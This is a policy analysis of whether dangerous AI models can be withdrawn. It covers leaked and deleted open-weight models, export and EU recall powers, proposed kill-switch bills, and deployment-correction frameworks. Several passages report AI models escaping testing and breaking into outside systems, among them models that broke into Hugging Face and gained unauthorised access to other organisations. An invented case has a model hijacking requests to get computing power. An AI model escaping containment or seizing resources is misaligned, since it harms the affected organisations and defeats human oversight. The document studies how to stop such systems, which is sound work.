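| Step | What it can stop | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model's page | New downloads from that page | All downloaded copies, and copies on other pages |
| Change the licence | Some companies' use of later versions | Earlier versions, and anyone who ignores licences |
| Send takedown notices | Downloads from sites that comply | Private copies and file-sharing networks |
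| Ask cloud companies to refuse the model | Use by those companies' customers | Copies on people's own machines, and copies the clouds don't recognise |
| Publish a corrected version | Use of the old version by people who switch | The old version everywhere else |

The most important hosting site is Hugging Face, where developers publish models and anyone can upload a modified one. It can disable a page without the uploader's agreement, but it hasn't always been consistent about doing so. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed several models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar models of President Biden.

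Licences mainly restrain companies that have lawyers and something to lose. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable, so a developer that has used one can set stricter terms only for later versions of the model. The House chairmen report that Chinese developers have begun to do this, with new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### The LLaMA leak

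The best-documented attempts to withdraw models date from 2023 and 2024. Those models were far weaker than today's, but people copied them much as they would now.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others, so Meta couldn't stop the sharing by contacting a single site.

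Users also put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub applied Meta's (2023) letter of 20 March to 403 repositories, or project pages, made up of one original and its copies. It published the letter the next day, so the removal was probably quick. Most of the delay was the roughly 17 days between the leak and the letter.

Most of the 403 pages probably contained a tool or link for downloading LLaMA's weights, rather than the weights themselves. GitHub doesn't accept ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and even the smallest LLaMA model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Removing the pages made LLaMA harder to find but did nothing to the BitTorrent copies.

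In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that its first Llama model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Programmers had also been adapting the model to cheaper hardware. Mondaq's *Llama Drama* describes one version that ran on a MacBook and a derivative by Stanford researchers, Alpaca, that could run on a phone. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download that July, so it had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the first model.

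### WizardLM-2, public for a few hours

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, which they made by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They deleted WizardLM-2 within hours. The team apologised the next day, saying it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reported.

Microsoft acted much faster than Meta, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*. A few hours was more than enough time to download it. Mixtral-8x22B has 141 billion parameters, or about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes.

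OctoAI, a commercial host, also had a copy, which it had launched for its customers as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" just before Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try the model after the withdrawal. Although OctoAI was open about which model it was, an official looking for WizardLM-2 in OctoAI's list of models could easily have missed it.

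By 26 April, the team had apparently deleted its older models as well, and a GitHub user, ethanc8 (2024), had begun to collect links to copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*. The user invited others to add more, but had not checked whether the copies matched the originals. Deleting an official page can make it easier for someone to pass off a tampered version as the original, because users who still want the model have no official copy to compare it with.

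### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. The model had been public for almost two years when its original page was removed from Hugging Face in August 2024, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai's post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model had been used to make sexual abuse images of children. Whether Runway removed the page for that reason is uncertain. During an earlier dispute over ownership, Hugging Face had said it might disable the page.

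The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address, and a user called aki0327 got an error when trying to download it for further training. A reply recommended another Hugging Face page with the same content. That copy dates from early September 2024, so at most a few weeks passed between the removal and the appearance of a widely used replacement.

Hugging Face's download counts cover only the last 30 days. An undated snapshot of its *SD v1.5* page shows 3.77 million downloads of the replacement. A later snapshot shows 2.36 million, although the number of people who had marked the model as a favourite had grown from 515 to 886. Long after Runway deleted its page, people and programs were still downloading the model millions of times a month from a single copy.

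These withdrawals are imperfect evidence, because nobody counted how many people were running the models before or after, and the developers tried only deletions and takedown notices. A company that feared a catastrophe and had a government's help might suppress more copies. Still, Microsoft's attempt suggests that even a developer that notices its mistake on the same day can't count on getting every copy back.

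### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from mid-February until late April, after the privacy regulator raised concerns. Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek.

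The Italian and South Korean measures concerned personal data that users sent to DeepSeek. They did not remove the weights from Hugging Face or from anyone's computer, and American cloud companies, including Microsoft, offered R1 on their own servers. People could still run the model at home, which sent DeepSeek no data and so largely avoided the regulators' complaint. The measures are weak evidence about whether a government could suppress a set of weights, because neither regulator tried to.

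An app ban would do little against misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Blocking DeepSeek's app wouldn't have stopped that tool from using downloaded weights or a copy on another company's servers.

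Developers still sometimes delete open-weight models. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that Microsoft took down a family of image models in 2026 and that users then shared copies. The account is brief and gives no reason for the removal. Users had also shared copies of WizardLM-2 after it was taken down.

### What the counts of copies miss

After two years, Tesla could report that 23,728 cars still lacked its Autopilot update. No developer of an open-weight model can count the copies that haven't been updated. The nearest figures are counts from hosting sites. Meta (2024) reported that people downloaded its Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times in the first week and shared over 600 derivative models on Hugging Face.

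Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model are running. A company that tests its software on fresh servers every night may download the same model hundreds of times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve a million people. Counts from Hugging Face also leave out copies that people share by BitTorrent, on drives or within a company, and derivatives that nobody uploads. The counts could be far too high or far too low, and no reliable estimate exists of the share of use they miss.

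Investigators with more power than researchers also struggle to track downloaded models. The two House committees spent seven months on their inquiry and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of that use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help find copies at companies that fill it in honestly, but people with a reason to hide a model would leave it out.

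Without a starting number or a current one, nobody can calculate R(t), the remaining share, for an open-weight model.

### How close open models are to the best hosted ones

The lack of a control channel would matter less if open-weight models were always far behind hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the time since the release of the first public closed model that matched or beat an open one on a general index of ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

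Those 177 days go back to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, since the first closed model to reach Kimi's score was Fable 5.1. Less than five months after the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn, anyone could download a model that beat it on this index. But the government was concerned about hacking, and a general index is weak evidence of a specific danger like that.

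In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI used older open models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

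How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions aren't publicly available. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. On any of these measurements, keeping a dangerous ability on a developer's server delays its arrival in open models by less than a year.

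Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers published this for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at the time.

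This also makes slow software updates more dangerous, because people who took months to update their browsers were relying partly on attackers being slow too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

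The House chairmen also worry about companies that would cooperate with a withdrawal. Smalley reports that they warned removing Chinese models from American companies could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen use such figures for telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but write that replacing AI derivatives "can take months of work". The two estimates are compatible if one company needs months and the whole economy needs years. Both are predictions, and a business whose software is built to switch easily between models might need only an afternoon.

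### Large models need costly hardware

A fair reply to all this is that having a file is not the same as being able to use it. The memory needed for the weights is roughly:

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Storing each parameter in four bits takes about 1,500 gigabytes, which requires 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory the model uses while running. By the same calculation, the largest LLaMA model needs about 33 gigabytes and fits on one such chip. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal.

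Costly hardware keeps most individuals from running the strongest open models at home, and the companies that can run them are easier to find. But a government can still run them, and so can a criminal group that rents servers for a week. Running a model of a given ability also takes less expensive hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less before. Storing a model is much cheaper than running it, so someone can download the weights now and wait for better hardware.

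### Many users depend on hosts

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it. They send requests to a company that runs it, and that company can refuse those requests, as Anthropic did. If the largest hosts were persuaded to drop a model, a lot of its use could end within hours. Updates by a few hosting companies similarly sped up the recovery from Heartbleed.

Getting hosts to drop a model is probably the most useful power anyone has over open weights, but it first affects the users who are less likely to do harm. As an invented example, suppose 95% of a model's use goes through hosts that agree to drop it, and 5% takes place on private machines. Suppose also that use on private machines is 20 times as likely to be harmful, because people planning a crime avoid companies that keep records. Private machines would then account for just over half the harm, all of which would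 continue after the hosts dropped the model. Some criminals, though, use commercial hosts because they are convenient.

Hosts would also have to recognise the model under other names and in modified forms. They could compare weights for similarity, which would catch lightly altered versions that a hash check would miss. A host in a country that rejected the reason for the withdrawal might not search for it.

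### What a recall power would cost

People choose open-weight models partly because nobody can take them away. AISI considers the release of dangerous weights a persistent and irreversible risk, but it also credits open models with providing a dependable base that the provider can't change or discontinue. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to a particular task, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. A developer able to withdraw every copy could also withdraw one from a hospital or a critic.

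In July 2026, an attacker used autonomous AI agents to break into Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this failed, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The analysis required sending the models large amounts of material from a real attack, which their safeguards are likely to block. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. Hugging Face has an interest in that advice because its business depends on open models, but Fable 5's customers complained of the same problem when they lost the model they were using for defence.

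Not all of these benefits depend on releasing the most capable weights immediately. A year-old model may suit a hospital that wants a stable, private model, but it probably won't suit a security team facing attackers who have the newest open model.

### The days before release

A developer can change its mind until it publishes the weights, and some Chinese companies now leave a gap between announcing a model and releasing it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It released them on 28 August, KIberblick reports. The later tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that two weeks of extra work did not produce strong safeguards.

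Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for about 11 days before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot also says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. Removing an ability may last longer than training a model to refuse, since less of the ability remains for a user to unlock, but someone with enough computing power could try to train it back in.

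If a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights, outsiders have time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw it. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in two days, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery about as quickly, so even an 11-day wait could be worthwhile, though it would be too short to reveal dangers that take months to appear. Commercial pressure can also shorten the wait. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because it lacked the computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies supply that capacity.

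In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that the US government should prepare tests for open models in advance, and that the tests should assume the built-in safeguards will fail after release. They acknowledge that the resulting standard might be too high for some models. They worry that officials without such tests will panic and ban open releases altogether.

### Stolen weights

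A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose them to a thief, an employee or a careless partner. It then has the same problem as the developer of an open-weight model, except that there is no public page to delete and it may not know who has a copy. LLaMA began as a restricted model, and someone leaked it.

A thief who wants an advantage over others may keep the stolen weights secret, so there could be far fewer copies than after a public release. If the developer learns of the theft early, seizing one group's computers might still stop the model. But a secret copy leaves no download count or list of mirrors, and the developer may not discover the theft until someone uses the model. Switching off the developer's hosted version would then cut off its customers and leave the thief's copy running.

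## Who can order a stop, and what the law can reach

The effect of a stop order depends a good deal on whom it binds. Carmakers, airlines and large AI companies usually obey because they have licences, assets and customers to lose, but a thief with stolen weights is unlikely to. Legal texts are good evidence of whom an order binds but poor evidence of how quickly a company will stop, since it can comply late or go to court.

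### Three established powers

| Power | Who must obey | Evidence required | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA orders a recall | The maker, which must notify owners and offer a free remedy. Owners can ignore it | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard, after the maker has had a chance to respond | The maker can refuse, and the government must then prove its case in federal court |
| The FAA issues an airworthiness directive | Anyone who operates the aircraft | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | A federal appeals court, with the directive normally in force meanwhile |
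| The California DMV suspends a driverless permit | The company with the permit | A finding that the cars are unsafe or that the company broke the rules, for instance by misrepresenting safety information | A hearing, which can come after the suspension takes effect |

NHTSA has to prove its case before it can force a company to act, which is one reason its investigations take years. The FAA and the California DMV can order a stop first and hear the company's objections afterwards. Their orders grounding the Boeing 737-9 and suspending Cruise took effect almost as soon as the agencies had decided to issue them.

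An airworthiness directive also applies to the aircraft itself, so someone who buys a second-hand A320 has to comply. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that nobody may run a particular set of weights. Neither the US export directive of June 2026 nor the EU's recall power works that way.

### The export letter to Anthropic

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement applied "until further notice", but the US government did not directly order Anthropic to switch off the models.

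Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses such letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

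An export letter could affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows restricted chip designs to a Chinese colleague there may need a licence.

It's doubtful that answering a prompt counts as releasing the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law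 to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it.

The government could reply that distillation lets people copy much of a model's ability anyway. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools. But that would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block them.

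The objections from the law firm and in the law review seem stronger to me than the government's likely replies, but the order ended before any court had to decide the dispute.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later.

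Anthropic disputed the order but complied within hours, so the legal doubts didn't delay the withdrawal. A developer willing to risk the penalties could have kept its model running while a judge considered the case.

### Unpublished reasons and no outside review

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, but Lutnick did not explain in it why the restrictions were necessary. He relied partly on a rule about exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he applied the restrictions to foreigners of every nationality.

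In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but is-informed letters don't need their formal approval. Kessler said the decision rested on a risk evaluation, and that a different part of the Commerce Department handles such evaluations.

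Whether the law required a wider review depends partly on which power Lutnick was using. He had also cited a provision on emerging technologies. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that provision. Kessler's explanation covers is-informed letters in general but doesn't address whether the department followed that process.

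### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

Even collecting passports would not have let Anthropic reliably identify which users were foreign nationals. Under the export rules, a lawful permanent resident of the United States is not a foreign national, whatever passport they have. Many requests also came through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the restriction could cover internal tools and autonomous agents that pass foreign employees' requests to the model. Anthropic might know that an American bank had sent a request without knowing which employee had typed it.

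The total shutdown was therefore a side effect. If Anthropic had served only a few customers whose staff had been carefully checked, the same letter might have left the model running for most of them. The department relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and listed the approved organisations in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

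A licence requirement makes some sense when the danger is that a foreign government will misuse a model. It makes much less sense when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because the model could do as much damage when the user is American.

Export law is also poorly suited to stopping models that people have already downloaded. The rules exempt widely available software, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that even Anthropic might have used this exemption. The exemption fits published weights much better than a model on Anthropic's servers. The government might be able to delay a release with an export letter, but it would probably lose that power once the weights were public.

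### The EU can ask for a recall

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

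Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model first. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on recalls doesn't repeat that condition. A provider would no doubt argue that a recall without an evaluation can't be "necessary and appropriate". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a recall as the most extreme step in a sequence that starts with requests for information.

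Providers also have a right to respond. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that they get the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules, which normally give them at least ten working days to reply before a measure takes effect. Authorities can skip that step in urgent cases.

In an emergency, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order a provider to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A dangerous model might therefore be harder to stop quickly if its provider had followed every rule.

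Either measure would apply to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, and keep the model running for everyone else. Lutnick's letter had a much wider effect because it covered foreigners everywhere.

### What "recall" could mean for downloaded weights

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines "recall" for AI systems (products such as chatbots) but not for the models inside them. The definition covers any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return, removal from service or disablement.

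Most of this definition achieves little when applied to downloaded weights. Returning a file is pointless if the sender keeps a copy, and the provider can't disable that copy. The definition also covers measures that aim at a result, so a provider could argue that it had carried out a recall by deleting its download page, writing to known customers and asking hosting sites to remove copies, even if every private copy kept running.

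The power also applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use Article 93 to order a hospital to delete a model it has downloaded, or a hosting site to remove somebody else's upload. The Act defines a "distributor" only for AI systems, not models. Its definition of a "deployer" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall based on that definition wouldn't cover somebody running the model at home for personal use.

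A developer outside Europe with few European customers might also ignore the request. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, however low the developer's turnover, but the Commission would still have to collect any fine it imposed.

A court could read "recall" more strictly and require a provider to show results, but that wouldn't give the provider a control channel it doesn't have. The Commission could achieve more by asking for a restriction before the provider publishes the weights.

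### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but that its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

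Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By the time any investigation begins, about five months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed its incident. That is slow, but the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks and the incidents were already over, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly officials would act in an emergency.

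Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. If the exclusion applies, the Commission may be unable to use its recall power against a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

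Christoph adds that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. A small team could quickly order a stop when the need is obvious, but it would struggle to evaluate several disputed models at once.

### Proposals in Congress

No US bill on stopping AI models had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

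The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, deals most directly with stopping a model that people already use, as opposed to blocking its release. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The draft would also have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which would address one of the gaps in the EU law.

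After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July (Yona, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, 2026, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*).

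*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) supports a power to order shutdowns by pointing out that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. But if nobody who could stop them knew what they were doing, the delay was in detection, and a power to order a shutdown helps only after someone notices the problem.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

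In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement. The requirement would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a company could have published its weights and still complied, as long as it could shut down the copies it controlled. This answered the objection that no open-weight developer could promise to stop a model running on strangers' computers, but it left out copies outside the developer's control, which are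 the hardest to stop.

The bill partly covered those copies in another way. It would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain customers were using to train or run models. This could have stopped a downloaded or stolen model on rented machines, whoever had made it. But the requirement would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and running a model usually takes far less.

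SB 1047 would also mainly have required developers to be able to shut down their models. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, and California's attorney general would have had to ask a court. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern O'Brien and colleagues had raised the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

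### Arguments over a standing power

The best argument for a standing legal power to stop AI models is that governments will try to stop them anyway. In June 2026, the US government did so under an export law, on contested grounds and with no settled way to appeal or to get the model restored. A statute could specify who decides, on what evidence and for how long. It could also cover cases that export law misses, such as a model that is dangerous whoever uses it. A company also might not stop its system voluntarily. Cruise knew the facts within hours of its 2023 crash and kept its cars running for weeks.

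The most obvious drawback of letting officials stop a model on weak evidence is that they will make mistakes. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users $20 million a day, while leaving it running would cause $2 billion of harm a day if the danger is real. Stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 1%. An official who sensibly stops a model at a 2% chance will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Each false alarm costs $60 million if a review takes three days, but $360 million if it takes 18, as it did for Fable 5. A power to act on weak evidence is therefore much easier to defend if a prompt review follows.

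A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the argument that the order was mainly a way to hurt the company. There is some evidence against this. Mayer Brown reports that later that month another developer limited the release of its new models at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Outsiders can't easily tell what the motive was when the government doesn't publish its reasons.

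Officials sometimes have good reason for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it, but they can withhold the technique and still publish the order, its legal basis and the conditions for lifting it. The four members of Congress offered to discuss the evidence in a classified meeting if necessary. The government has instead extended secrecy to its general rules. It reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for advanced models in August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. He also said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

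Some critics oppose a standing power to order a stop, even with better procedures. Just Security reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls and called the June order an escalation in the centralised control of computing. A statute would make such control more predictable but also permanent.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. The company objected that if everyone had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest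 in making this argument, but the four members of Congress raised a similar point when they asked whether other public models had the same ability.

Amodei's proposal would work better before a release than in an emergency. Anthropic, government testers and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the jailbreak became known. Officials who believe an attack is under way can't wait for another assessment of that length. They would need the power to stop the model first, and a deadline for showing afterward that they were right.

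## Analyses and exercises: does the comparison with cars hold for AI?

A power to order a stop is of little use if nobody can carry out the order. Past recalls and shutdowns seem to support two opposite predictions about whether anyone could. Both are partly right, but both go further than the evidence. The first is that developers can halt a dangerous hosted model, because robotaxi companies and AI developers have restricted or withdrawn systems within hours. The second is that nobody can take back a model the public has downloaded, because large car recalls almost always miss some of the cars.

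### The argument that hosted models are easy to stop

The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. An operator with a working control channel can stop a system quickly.
2. The developer of a hosted model has a working control channel.
3. Therefore, the developer can stop a hosted model quickly.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, and there is good evidence for both. Waymo barred 3,791 cars from certain roads on the day one of them drove into flood water, and Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in under five hours. In this respect, a hosted model is much more like a robotaxi fleet than like privately owned cars.

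In both cases, "quickly" describes only the time after somebody already knew about the danger, but harm can begin long before that. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect late detection. The signs may be scattered among the developer, its cloud partners and the companies whose apps use the model. A patient attacker can also spread an operation over so much time that no single step looks suspicious.

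A more sensitive alarm helps only up to a point, because staff stop taking it seriously if it is usually wrong. Suppose customers send a model a billion requests a day, 100 of which are part of a serious attack. An alarm that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless requests produces 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day. The developer could reasonably block every flagged request, but it couldn't shut down the model each time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for a shutdown.

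Some failures also happen too fast for people to handle. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault. A stop that took five hours would have come too late to prevent any of that loss.

### Deciding in advance

In *Deployment Corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle as much as possible before an emergency. Their four-stage framework is based on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and names the people who may order a correction. The developer then monitors the model, carries out a correction if necessary, and afterwards decides whether to repair the model and bring it back.

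The corrections range from blocking one user to a shutdown, which can be more or less severe. A developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model and its data. It can also rule out redeployment until an independent reviewer approves. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights, so its withdrawal of the model was a fairly mild form of shutdown.

One of the framework's hypothetical cases shows how a plan could save time. At about 1 a.m., a hosted model starts giving many customers answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit on bad answers cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team concludes that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the team's leader order a full shutdown. The team later discovers that the model itself hijacked the requests to get more computing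 power.

Even in this favourable story, the staff needed several hours to understand the problem. The case is also invented, so it can't show that a real night shift would dare to shut down a company's main product. *Deployment Corrections* is a proposal supported mainly by practices in other industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same measures as one layer of a broader defence, for dangers that pre-release testing has missed.

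### Reluctant operators, dependent customers and rival models

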